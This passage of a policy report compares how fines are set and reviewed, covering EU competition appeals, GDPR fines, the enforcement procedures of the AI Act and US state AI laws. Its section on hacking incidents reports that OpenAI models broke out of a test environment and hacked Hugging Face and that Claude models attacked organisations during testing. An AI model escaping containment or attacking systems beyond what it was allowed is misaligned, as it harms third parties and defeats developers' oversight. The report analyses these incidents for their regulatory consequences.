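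The courts cut fines by less than companies' success rate suggests. The average reduction was €8.4 million across all 234 appellants, including those who won nothing, and the average original fine was €31 million across all 467 groups. Reductions therefore totalled roughly €2 billion on €14.6 billion of fines, so about 87% of the money remained due after appeal. In the earlier example, that is above the 71% needed for agency fines to deter more than slower court penalties, but below the 95% needed if companies kept their money until the appeal ended.

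Courts may cut or annul AI fines more often than the fines in this sample. More than half of the groups in the sample had received a reduction or full immunity from the Commission for confessing, and a company that has confessed can hardly dispute the facts later. Few AI companies will have an accomplice who might confess first, so they will have less reason to confess. The sample also leaves out appeals that were still undecided in February 2014, which may have been the hardest cases.

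Companies seem to have won less often over time. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Some statistics to feed the debate on the checks and balances* (2010) reports that the General Court annulled or reduced something in 62% of 226 cartel cases between 1995 and 2005, but in 43% of 56 cases between 2006 and 2009. Clifford Chance's *Article on Appealing EU Cartel Decisions Before the European Courts* (2017) puts the share of successful applicants at about one-third by 2017. The trend is rough because the sources may count cases differently. The Commission may have become more careful, particularly after it published a method for calculating fines in 1998, or the judges may have become more deferential. Win rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as they could not settle whether the SEC's in-house judges were biased.

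*Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025), the most recent count, covers only the Court of Justice. It examines the Court's 241 judgments on the Commission's competition decisions from November 2014 to November 2024. The Commission lost at least partly in 30 (24.6%) of the 122 judgments that concerned cartels, other restrictive agreements or abuses of a dominant position. Fifteen of these losses were on procedure alone, ten on substance alone and five on both. Only four antitrust losses were due to how the Commission had calculated a fine.

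The count of 30 lost judgments overstates the number of bad decisions, because each company in a case can bring its own appeal. At least 11 of the judgments came from three investigations, into Italian steel, disc drives and French supermarkets. Some losses concerned inspections or demands for information and involved no fine.

In that study, the Commission's record against dominant companies looks almost perfect, with one defeat (Intel) in cases purely about abuse of dominance. Similarly, Petit (2011) reported that EU judges had never fully annulled a finding of abuse and had cut the fine in 2 of 11 cases, compared with almost 45% of applications in cases about anti-competitive agreements. But Schrepel and Parrish did not count General Court judgments, which include two of the Commission's worst defeats.

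### Intel, Qualcomm and Google

The largest fines are more useful for seeing what goes wrong.

| Fine | Original amount | Amount after review | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €1.06 billion (2009) | €237 million (2025) | Faulty economic analysis |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple | €997 million (2018) | Nothing (2022) | Breaches of procedure and incomplete analysis |
| Google AdSense | €1.49 billion (2019) | Nothing (2024) | Gaps in the analysis of contracts |
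| Google Android | €4.34 billion (2018) | €4.125 billion (2026) | One unproven abuse out of several |

In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel for giving rebates to computer makers that bought most or all of their processors from it, and for paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or cancel computers containing chips from its rival AMD. The General Court rejected Intel's appeal in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice told the General Court to reconsider the case, and in 2022 the General Court annulled most of the Commission's decision.

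The Commission had tried to show that a rival as efficient as Intel could not have matched the rebates without selling at a loss. The General Court found this analysis "vitiated by errors", according to Slaughter and May's *General Court annuls European Commission's 2009 €1.06 billion fine on Intel*. The Commission had also not properly considered how long the rebates lasted and how much of the market they affected.

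The evidence about the payments held up, so in 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for them alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) explains that the General Court cut it again in December 2025 because relatively few computers were involved and there was a 12-month gap between some of the payments. The judges used their unlimited jurisdiction to set a figure they thought fairer, without finding the new decision unlawful. This avoided a third round before the Commission, but the final figure came more than 16 years after the original fine and was 22% as large.

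In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's fine on Qualcomm for paying Apple to use only Qualcomm's phone chips. The Commission had not properly recorded its meetings with other companies, so the company could not search those records for evidence in its favour. The Commission had also narrowed its case between the accusation and the decision without letting Qualcomm adapt its economic evidence. And it had given too little weight to the fact that no other supplier met Apple's technical needs for most of the chips in question, so the payments could hardly have shut rivals out. The Commission did not appeal. The court left a smaller fine on Qualcomm, for selling other chips below cost, almost unchanged at €238.7 million.

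In the AdSense case, the Commission fined Google for contracts that restricted websites from showing search advertisements from its rivals. In September 2024 the General Court agreed with most of the Commission's findings but annulled the whole fine, because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the clauses lasted and how much of the market they covered.

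In the Android case, the Commission objected to several conditions that Google imposed on phone makers. In 2022, the General Court rejected the part about revenue-sharing agreements, partly because the Commission had refused Google a hearing on important economic evidence, and cut the fine by 5%. Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) reported that the Court of Justice upheld the rest on 2 July 2026. The fine remains the EU's largest in an antitrust case.

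Including the second Qualcomm fine and the Google Shopping fine, which the judges upheld in full, these six fines began at about €10.6 billion. The courts left about two-thirds of that in place, much less than the 87% for cartels. In a cartel the agreement itself is usually the offence, but in most of these cases the Commission had to estimate how a contract would affect competitors, and it lost mostly on those estimates. The part of the Intel case that lasted concerned payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo, whose purpose was fairly obvious.

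An AI regulator could expect something similar. A fine for releasing a model without a required document depends on whether the document existed, while a fine for failing to reduce a serious risk sufficiently depends on an estimate of the risk, which the company's lawyers will spend years attacking.

### Privacy fines

#### OpenAI

The Garante, the Italian privacy regulator that restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court's reasoning, reported in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), was about who had the right to decide.

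Under the GDPR, one national regulator leads cross-border cases against any company with a main base in Europe. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so every national regulator could act. In February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base and became the lead authority. Italy's regulator, the Garante, continued its case, arguing that the breaches it was punishing had ended by then. The court rejected this argument because judges would have to examine the merits just to find out who could hear the case. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. According to that opinion, a case must move to the new lead authority if nobody has reached a final decision.

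The Garante could have foreseen this, since the opinion was nearly five years old and other regulators had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. To keep the case, it would have had to fine OpenAI within about 11 months of restricting ChatGPT. Its 2023 emergency order did not have the same problem, because Italy still had the power to act when the Garante issued it.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That may go slightly too far, because Ireland could still investigate the same conduct. But according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine was the only final GDPR action against generative AI in Europe, so for now none stands. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models, because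 only the Commission can fine their providers.

#### Amazon

Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for the way it used personal data to target advertisements, and set a daily penalty of €746,000 if Amazon did not change its practices. Amazon appealed that October. A lower court did not reject the appeal until March 2025, and the CNPD's decision had no effect while the litigation continued (PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026)).

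On 12 March 2026 a higher court in Luxembourg largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine. Paperjam's *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) reports the court found two shortcomings in the regulator's decision. Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reports that the regulator had not done its analysis properly and had to reassess the case.

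The missing analysis probably concerned fault. In December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German landlord that regulators may fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to find that a provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A Commission decision that proved the breach but did not address fault could be annulled for the same reason.

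The CNPD (2026) presented the ruling as a partial success, because the court had confirmed its main findings and Amazon had changed its data processing. This account serves the CNPD's interests, but it is fair. By August the regulator was preparing a new decision with the other EU regulators, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). Any new fine will come at least five years after the original one, and Amazon can appeal again.

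#### 1&1

In December 2019 Germany's federal privacy regulator fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave out customers' details to anyone who could supply a name and a date of birth. A woman had used this to get her former partner's new phone number. In November 2020 a court in Bonn agreed that 1&1 had broken the law but cut the fine to €900,000. The judges thought the company's fault was slight and that the regulator had relied too heavily on turnover in setting the amount.

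German courts hear such cases afresh, so the judges could set their own figure without finding a legal error in the regulator's. The dispute took 11 months, far less than Amazon's. It was a simple case with agreed facts, but it suggests that a full review need not be slower than a narrow one, and may be quicker because the court doesn't have to send the case back.

These three cases are a poor guide to how most privacy fines fare, because a regulator's defeat is more newsworthy than its victory. France's highest administrative court upheld a €50 million fine on Google in 2020, and the Irish High Court upheld the €530 million fine on TikTok in June 2026.

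### Who pays for a mistake

When EU judges cancel or reduce a competition fine that the company has already paid, the Commission must return the money with interest. The Court of Justice confirmed this in a case brought by Deutsche Telekom (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Commission must pay interest on fines it has unduly imposed*, 2024). The Commission paid Intel €515 million to settle its claim for interest, according to Crofts's *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest* (2025). That is more than twice the fine Intel now owes, and it comes from the EU's budget.

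Intel may not have gained overall. The Commission held Intel's €1.06 billion for about 13 years, so €515 million equals simple interest of slightly under 4% a year. If Intel could have earned 10% a year on the money, compounded, it would have made about €2.6 billion. Both the public and the company lost from the mistake, though a company can reduce its loss by giving a bank guarantee instead of paying.

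Interest can compensate a company for a wrongful fine, but it does little to make up for a wrongful ban. In 2013 the Commission stopped the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT. EU judges annulled that decision in 2017, but by then another competitor, FedEx, had bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, and the Court of Justice rejected its final appeal in December 2023. To win damages from the Commission, a company has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and that the breach caused its loss, which is much harder than showing that a decision was unlawful. If the Commission wrongly ordered an AI model off the market for a year, the provider might win in court and still recover nothing. Premise 4 is therefore weaker for the urgent orders that stop harms than it is for fines.

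Annulment can also hurt victims. A national court hearing a damages claim cannot contradict the Commission's finding that a company broke EU competition law, so victims need not prove the breach themselves. If EU judges annul the finding, victims have to prove the breach, often many years after the events.

Defeats in court also damage the regulator's credibility, which weakens its position in settlements. If a few famous defeats lead companies to put a fine's chance of surviving a court challenge at 65% instead of 90%, the regulator has to accept €25 million less to settle a €100 million fine, even from a company with no real defence.

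### Whether frequent correction is a good sign

Defenders of agency fines can reply that judges who often cut them are doing what *Menarini* requires. Hüschelrath and Smuda cite the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that appeals catch errors cheaply because people who have suffered an error have the most reason to appeal. Officials who expect a court to read their decisions closely will probably also write better ones.

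The theory works less well when appealing costs little compared with the fine. Half of the cartel members appealed, and 92% of them asked the judges to cancel the whole fine, although many had confessed. An appeal is therefore weak evidence that the agency made a mistake. Some companies probably appealed to delay payment or to see whether the judges would reduce the fine.

A successful appeal also does not usually mean that the company was innocent. The Commission later issued new decisions, with fines, in all nine cartel cases where the General Court had fully annulled its decisions between 2006 and 2009. In the Italian steel case, the judges annulled the Commission's 2002 and 2009 decisions on procedural grounds, then largely upheld its third in 2024, more than two decades after the cartel ended. The judges in the Amazon and 1&1 cases also confirmed the breaches.

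Wrongful fines seem to be rarer than one would expect from the success rates of appeals, but agencies can set fines several times too high. In the Intel and 1&1 cases, the courts removed most of the fine although both companies had broken the law.

A better test of the system is whether an agency stops making a mistake once judges have pointed it out. The Commission's record is mixed. In March 2017 the General Court annulled the UPS decision because the Commission had relied on the final version of an economic model without showing it to the company. In 2018 the Commission fined Qualcomm and Google in decisions that the court later faulted, partly because the companies had not been given a proper chance to respond on the economic evidence. Much of the work on both cases would have been finished before the UPS ruling, but the Commission still had ten months to fix the Qualcomm decision and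 sixteen to fix the Android one.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A provider may update its model several times during an investigation, and the Commission may want to repeat its tests on the newest version after sending its preliminary findings. If it relies on the new results, it should let the provider answer them before it imposes the fine. That would take at least another three weeks under the current procedure, whereas judges take about four years on average to decide a cartel appeal.

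## Who can fine AI companies under the laws now in force

AI laws use all four arrangements, and the EU AI Act uses two of them. The table sorts the main laws by who sets the fine and gives the maximum fine for the most serious breach each law covers. Lesser breaches often have lower maximums.

| Arrangement | Law | Who sets the fine | Highest fine | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agency penalty | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | EU courts, which can change the amount |
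| Binding agency penalty | EU AI Act, systems built on the provider's own model or part of a very large platform | The Commission's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover | EU courts, which can change the amount |
| Binding agency penalty | EU AI Act, other systems, in most member states | National authority | €35 million or 7% of turnover | National courts |
| Binding agency penalty | California privacy law | State privacy agency | About $8,000 per violation | State courts, which mostly defer |
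| Binding agency penalty | New York City hiring-algorithm law | City administrative tribunal | $1,500 per violation | State courts |
| Non-binding agency penalty | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | A district court decides if the company objects |
| Court-imposed penalty | EU AI Act in Denmark | Criminal court | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Higher courts |
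| Court-imposed penalty | California's SB 53 | State court | $1 million per violation | Higher courts |
| Court-imposed penalty | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State court | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Higher courts |
| Court-imposed penalty | Texas's AI law | State court | $200,000 per violation | Higher courts |
| Court-imposed penalty | US Take It Down Act | Federal court | About $53,000 per violation | Higher courts |
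| Agreed penalty | US securities law, false claims about AI | SEC and the company | Whatever they agree | None, as the company gives up its appeal |

Maximum fines differ far more than the procedures for imposing them. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum would be $1 million per violation under California's frontier AI law and about $20,000 in South Korea.

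### Three fining regimes in one EU law

The AI Act divides the power to fine according to what a company supplies, and national authorities hold it by default. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring. They can fine up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

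If Tarn, the voice-cloning company, had a turnover of €40 million and failed to mark its clips as artificial, it could be fined at most €1.2 million, not €15 million.

National authorities have had few grounds for fines so far. They can enforce the bans and some transparency duties, but the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Wilson Sonsini notes that generators on the market before 2 August 2026 also had until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark artificial audio, images, video and text.

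#### The AI Office as a product regulator

The same amendment moved enforcement for two groups of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The Office is now the only enforcer for both groups (Council of the European Union, 2026). The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, which includes most of the well-known chatbots. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions apply in areas such as policing, border control and finance. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

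A chatbot developer thus has one supervisor under the Act instead of 27, and the jurisdiction dispute that undid Italy's fine on OpenAI should not recur. But enforcement is slower, because a national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Italy's privacy regulator could still restrict ChatGPT within days under privacy law, but under the AI Act it would have to send a request and wait for the Office's answer.

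The Office has stronger tools against these products than the Commission has against the models underneath them:

- It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day.
- It can order a company to keep the data and documents it needs to assess a breach.
- It can inspect offices in the EU, and can make a company that broke the rules pay for the whole investigation.

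The Act is less clear about periodic penalties for models. In the European Commission's text, Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists what the Commission must consider in setting an amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. The Commission could fine a provider for ignoring a measure it had requested, but a provider charged daily would have a good argument that the Act does not authorise the charge. The rules on model investigations also contain no express order to preserve evidence, so if the Commission wants an old version of a model, it has to request access before the developer deletes it.

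#### Courts in Denmark

The Act makes an exception for countries whose legal systems leave fines to the courts, but its current wording, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, does not name them. The GDPR has a similar exception, and its preamble names Denmark and Estonia. In Denmark a criminal court sets the fine. Estonia's version is closer to an agency penalty because the regulator sets the fine, though under the procedure for minor offences.

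A Danish privacy case gives some idea of how court-imposed fines work. In 2019 Denmark's privacy regulator reported the furniture chain ILVA to the police for keeping data on about 350,000 former customers for too long, and recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner. A court in Aarhus imposed 100,000 kroner in 2021. Prosecutors appealed, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice was still answering questions about how to calculate the maximum fine. Even if the Aarhus court was right about the amount, a company that expects one-fifteenth of the recommended fine, six years later, does not face the same deterrent as one across the border in Germany.

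### How the Commission fines a model provider

Apart from urgent interim orders, the Commission must go through several stages before it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model. Most of the rules are in the implementing regulation of July 2026, which entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can request documents and information without opening a case. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

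**Testing.** The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. It can ask for the same access the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to turn off logging of the testers' activity. That should make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train the next version to pass them.

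When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who seems to lack independence. Recent contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, probably because few people who have never worked for a company that makes these models are able to test them.

Before ordering a provider to change, restrict or recall a model, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with it (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Many cases will probably end at this stage, without a fine or a ruling.

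If the Commission wants to fine the provider, it opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more. The reply is limited to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words, excluding supporting evidence. The regulation provides for no oral hearing, unlike the Commission's competition procedure. A provider could argue that a dispute about how to test a model needs a hearing, because engineers can question each other's methods much faster in person than in writing.

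Once a provider has the Commission's preliminary findings, it can see the documents they mention, with business secrets redacted. Normally, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can read the rest of the file unredacted. This protects rivals, whose models the Commission may have tested for comparison. But the provider's own staff, who understand its model best, may never see those comparisons, and the outside experts will need time to learn how the model works.

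The Commission can close the case or impose a fine, which the provider can appeal to the EU courts. A provider that appeals must pay the fine provisionally or provide a guarantee, as in competition cases, so Ireland's problem of uncollected fines should not arise.

The Commission must also impose any fine within five years of the end of a breach, but it restarts that period each time it requests information or model access, invites the provider to a dialogue or opens proceedings. The total is normally capped at ten years, excluding time spent in the EU courts. If a provider ended a breach in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it. A request for information in June 2030 would extend the deadline to June 2035, and further requests could extend it to March 2037 at the latest, plus any time in court. The limit protects providers from an endless threat of fines, but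 it puts very little pressure on the Commission to act before the model is obsolete.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they were not so simple. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most powerful models, received extra questions.

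Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the European Commission had asked AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked companies about copyright if they had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

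The copyright questions are the most likely to lead to a quick penalty, because it is easy to check whether a company has published a summary. Virkkunen's security questions are more important, but the answers can be long, plausible and hard to check.

#### The hacking incidents

The first serious test involves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and mentioned that models could be recalled.

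By 12 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

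It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's best argument is that a provider of a model already on sale must assess and reduce that model's risks, wherever the failure occurs. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be much weaker if the model had never left the laboratory.

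The companies might also object that the Hugging Face hack happened in July, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. European law generally forbids imposing a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on what the companies did after that date, such as whether they kept using the same inadequate safeguards or were slow to report later incidents. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

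Regulators cannot yet fine providers over some older models, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

The earliest likely opening of a case is nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The Commission took two years from opening a case to fine the social network X, over breaches that were fairly easy to prove. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would lead to a fine in December 2028. The Commission may well be faster, since it already has the companies' answers, but the minimum 21 days for a reply will be a tiny part of the total. A fine is therefore unlikely to influence how these companies test the models they are building now, though fear of one might.

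### American states

California enforces its main law on advanced AI through the courts and its privacy law through an agency. The AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue those that don't, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

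The law usefully punishes a developer for breaking its own published promises. The attorney general has to show a court only that the company said it would run a test and did not, rather than that a model was dangerous. But a company can protect itself by promising less. The list of reportable incidents is also narrow. It would usually not include an agent hacking another company without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that increased the risk of a catastrophe.

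The ceiling of $1 million per violation is low for the companies concerned. A large frontier developer has, by definition, annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the ceiling is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. It would take fifteen proven violations to match the lowest maximum fine the EU sets for a model provider. The penalty probably matters less to such a company than the evidence that would come out in court, or the effect of the lawsuit on its customers.

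New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The attorney general sues, and the court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, also relies on the attorney general, but gives a company 60 days to fix a problem before the state can sue. A court can then impose between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation that the company could not have fixed. The 60 days make sense for a missing notice, but if Tarn's app is draining pensioners' savings at €2 million a month, they could allow about €4 million more in losses before the state can sue.

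All three laws depend on one elected official with many other responsibilities. They may also depend on federal politics, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

#### A state agency that fines directly

California's privacy agency can fine a company itself. It must first give the company at least 30 days' notice and hold a proceeding on whether there is probable cause that the company broke the law. It then holds a formal hearing before an administrative law judge. The fine is about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation was intentional or involved the data of someone the company knew was under 16. Courts can overturn the decision only for abuse of discretion, which is close to the limited review of Ofcom's fines.

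Each person affected can count as a separate violation, so these small amounts can add up. If a company ignored the requests of 10,000 Californians, the maximum fine would be about $27 million. The agency has settled for much less than that. In September 2025 it announced that the retailer Tractor Supply had agreed to pay a $1.35 million fine, partly for not telling job applicants about their privacy rights.

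From January 2027 the agency can also enforce rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies must tell people about the technology and in many cases let them opt out. These rules make the agency one of the few American bodies that can fine a company for how it uses AI without first going to court. They cover how companies use people's data, so they would not help much against an unsafe model.

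### Federal agencies with partial powers

The United States has no federal AI regulator, so existing agencies apply general laws. The FTC can act against a company that lies about its AI, but it generally cannot fine the company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop and, if the company breaks the order, ask a federal court to impose a penalty of about $53,000 per violation.

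For example, in a first-offence case, the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the product's limits. A later FTC can also undo such orders. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, because the FTC's new leaders thought the original case was unjustified.

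Congress can let the FTC seek penalties for a first offence by making a breach of a specific law count as a breach of an FTC rule. It did so in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

The maximum fine under that law depends on the number of violations, not the size of the company. A platform that ignored 20 requests could owe about $1 million, and one that ignored 10,000 could owe more than $500 million. This suits some AI harms better than a cap based on turnover, because a small company that hurts many people can face a large fine. It works only if each victim knows about the image and makes a request, and if the company can pay.

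The SEC has mostly obtained penalties for false claims about AI through settlements. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 after the SEC accused them of exaggerating their use of AI. The SEC can still collect such penalties without a trial because a company that settles gives up its right to a jury. The two fines are useful evidence that ordinary securities law covers exaggerated claims about AI, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the SEC would win a contested case about what a model can do.

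### An objection that cancels the fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry impose small fines, up to 30 million won, for failures such as not telling users that they are dealing with generative AI or ignoring an order to correct a breach. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's general law on such fines gives a company 60 days to object. An objection cancels the ministry's fine, and a district court decides whether to impose one. This resembles the American telecoms regulator's non-binding fines but improves on them by requiring the ministry to pass the case to the court within 14 days, whereas the American fine depends on the Justice Department choosing to sue. A Korean company therefore cannot object in the hope that the government will drop the case.

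A country that wanted larger non-binding fines could copy this. The court would need enough judges, because a company facing a $50 million fine would nearly always object. Most companies would presumably pay a $20,000 fine.

### Fines that nobody imposes

New York City's Local Law 144 lets officials fine employers but gives them little means of finding breaches. It requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to have the tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection department has enforced the law since July 2023 by bringing cases before the city's administrative tribunal or a court. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could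 owe about $546,000.

State auditors examined the first two years and published their findings in December 2025. The department had received two complaints about these tools. It had looked at the websites and notices of 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department.

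The department therefore missed most of the apparent problems even at companies it had chosen to examine. The auditors' 17 are only possible violations, since an employer may have had a good explanation, but even half of them would be far more than the one the department found. The fine was large enough to matter to many employers, but the chance of punishment was close to zero, so the expected penalty was small.

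The law's wording made violations harder to detect. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits did not prove that anyone had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. Rejected applicants can also hardly complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned.

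The AI Office has more expertise and can impose much larger fines, but it shares part of this problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims. The Office has opened channels for complaints and for confidential reports from people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those reports may be its best source of information, because the public cannot see when a laboratory has skipped a test.

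The number of investigators limits how many cases the Office can pursue. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people when the powers began. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two unit figures are close enough that they probably describe the same team at different times.

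Suppose a contested case takes six of those 36 people two years. If the unit did nothing else, it could run six cases at once and finish three a year. More than 30 companies received requests in August, so each would face roughly a 10% chance of a completed case in any year. If a breach saved a company €50 million, the fine would have to exceed €500 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. A 3% ceiling allows a fine that large only if the company's turnover is above about €17 billion. Doubling the team would halve the fine needed, and 36 more salaries would cost the EU a few million euros a year.

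## The Grok image scandal: one harm, several routes

The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in images without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. Eleven months earlier, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make such images on a huge scale, regulators had to rely on older laws about online platforms, privacy and obscenity.

Grok's maker, xAI, and the social network X both belong to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Around 29 December 2025 Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit pictures posted on X, and many used it to undress strangers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days (about 270,000 a day), and that 23,338 of the 3 million appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) repeats these figures.

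Not all of these images were illegal. According to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reported images as possible child exploitation and found that none had yet met the legal threshold. Most of the January dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir's list of official responses.

| Date | Days since launch | Who acted | What happened |
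|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 0 | X | Launches image editing with Grok |
| 3 January 2026 | 5 | India's IT ministry | Sends X a notice demanding a report on what it has done to comply |
| 8 January | 10 | European Commission | Orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | 11 | X | Limits image generation to paying users |
| 10 January | 12 | Indonesia | Blocks Grok |
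| 11 January | 13 | Malaysia | Blocks Grok |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom | Opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | 16 | X | Announces limits on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | 18 | California's attorney general | Sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 26 January | 28 | European Commission | Opens a case against X |
| 26 March | 87 | Amsterdam District Court | Bans the undressing function, with daily penalties |
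| 14 October | 289 | Ofcom | Narrows its investigation, with no provisional findings yet |
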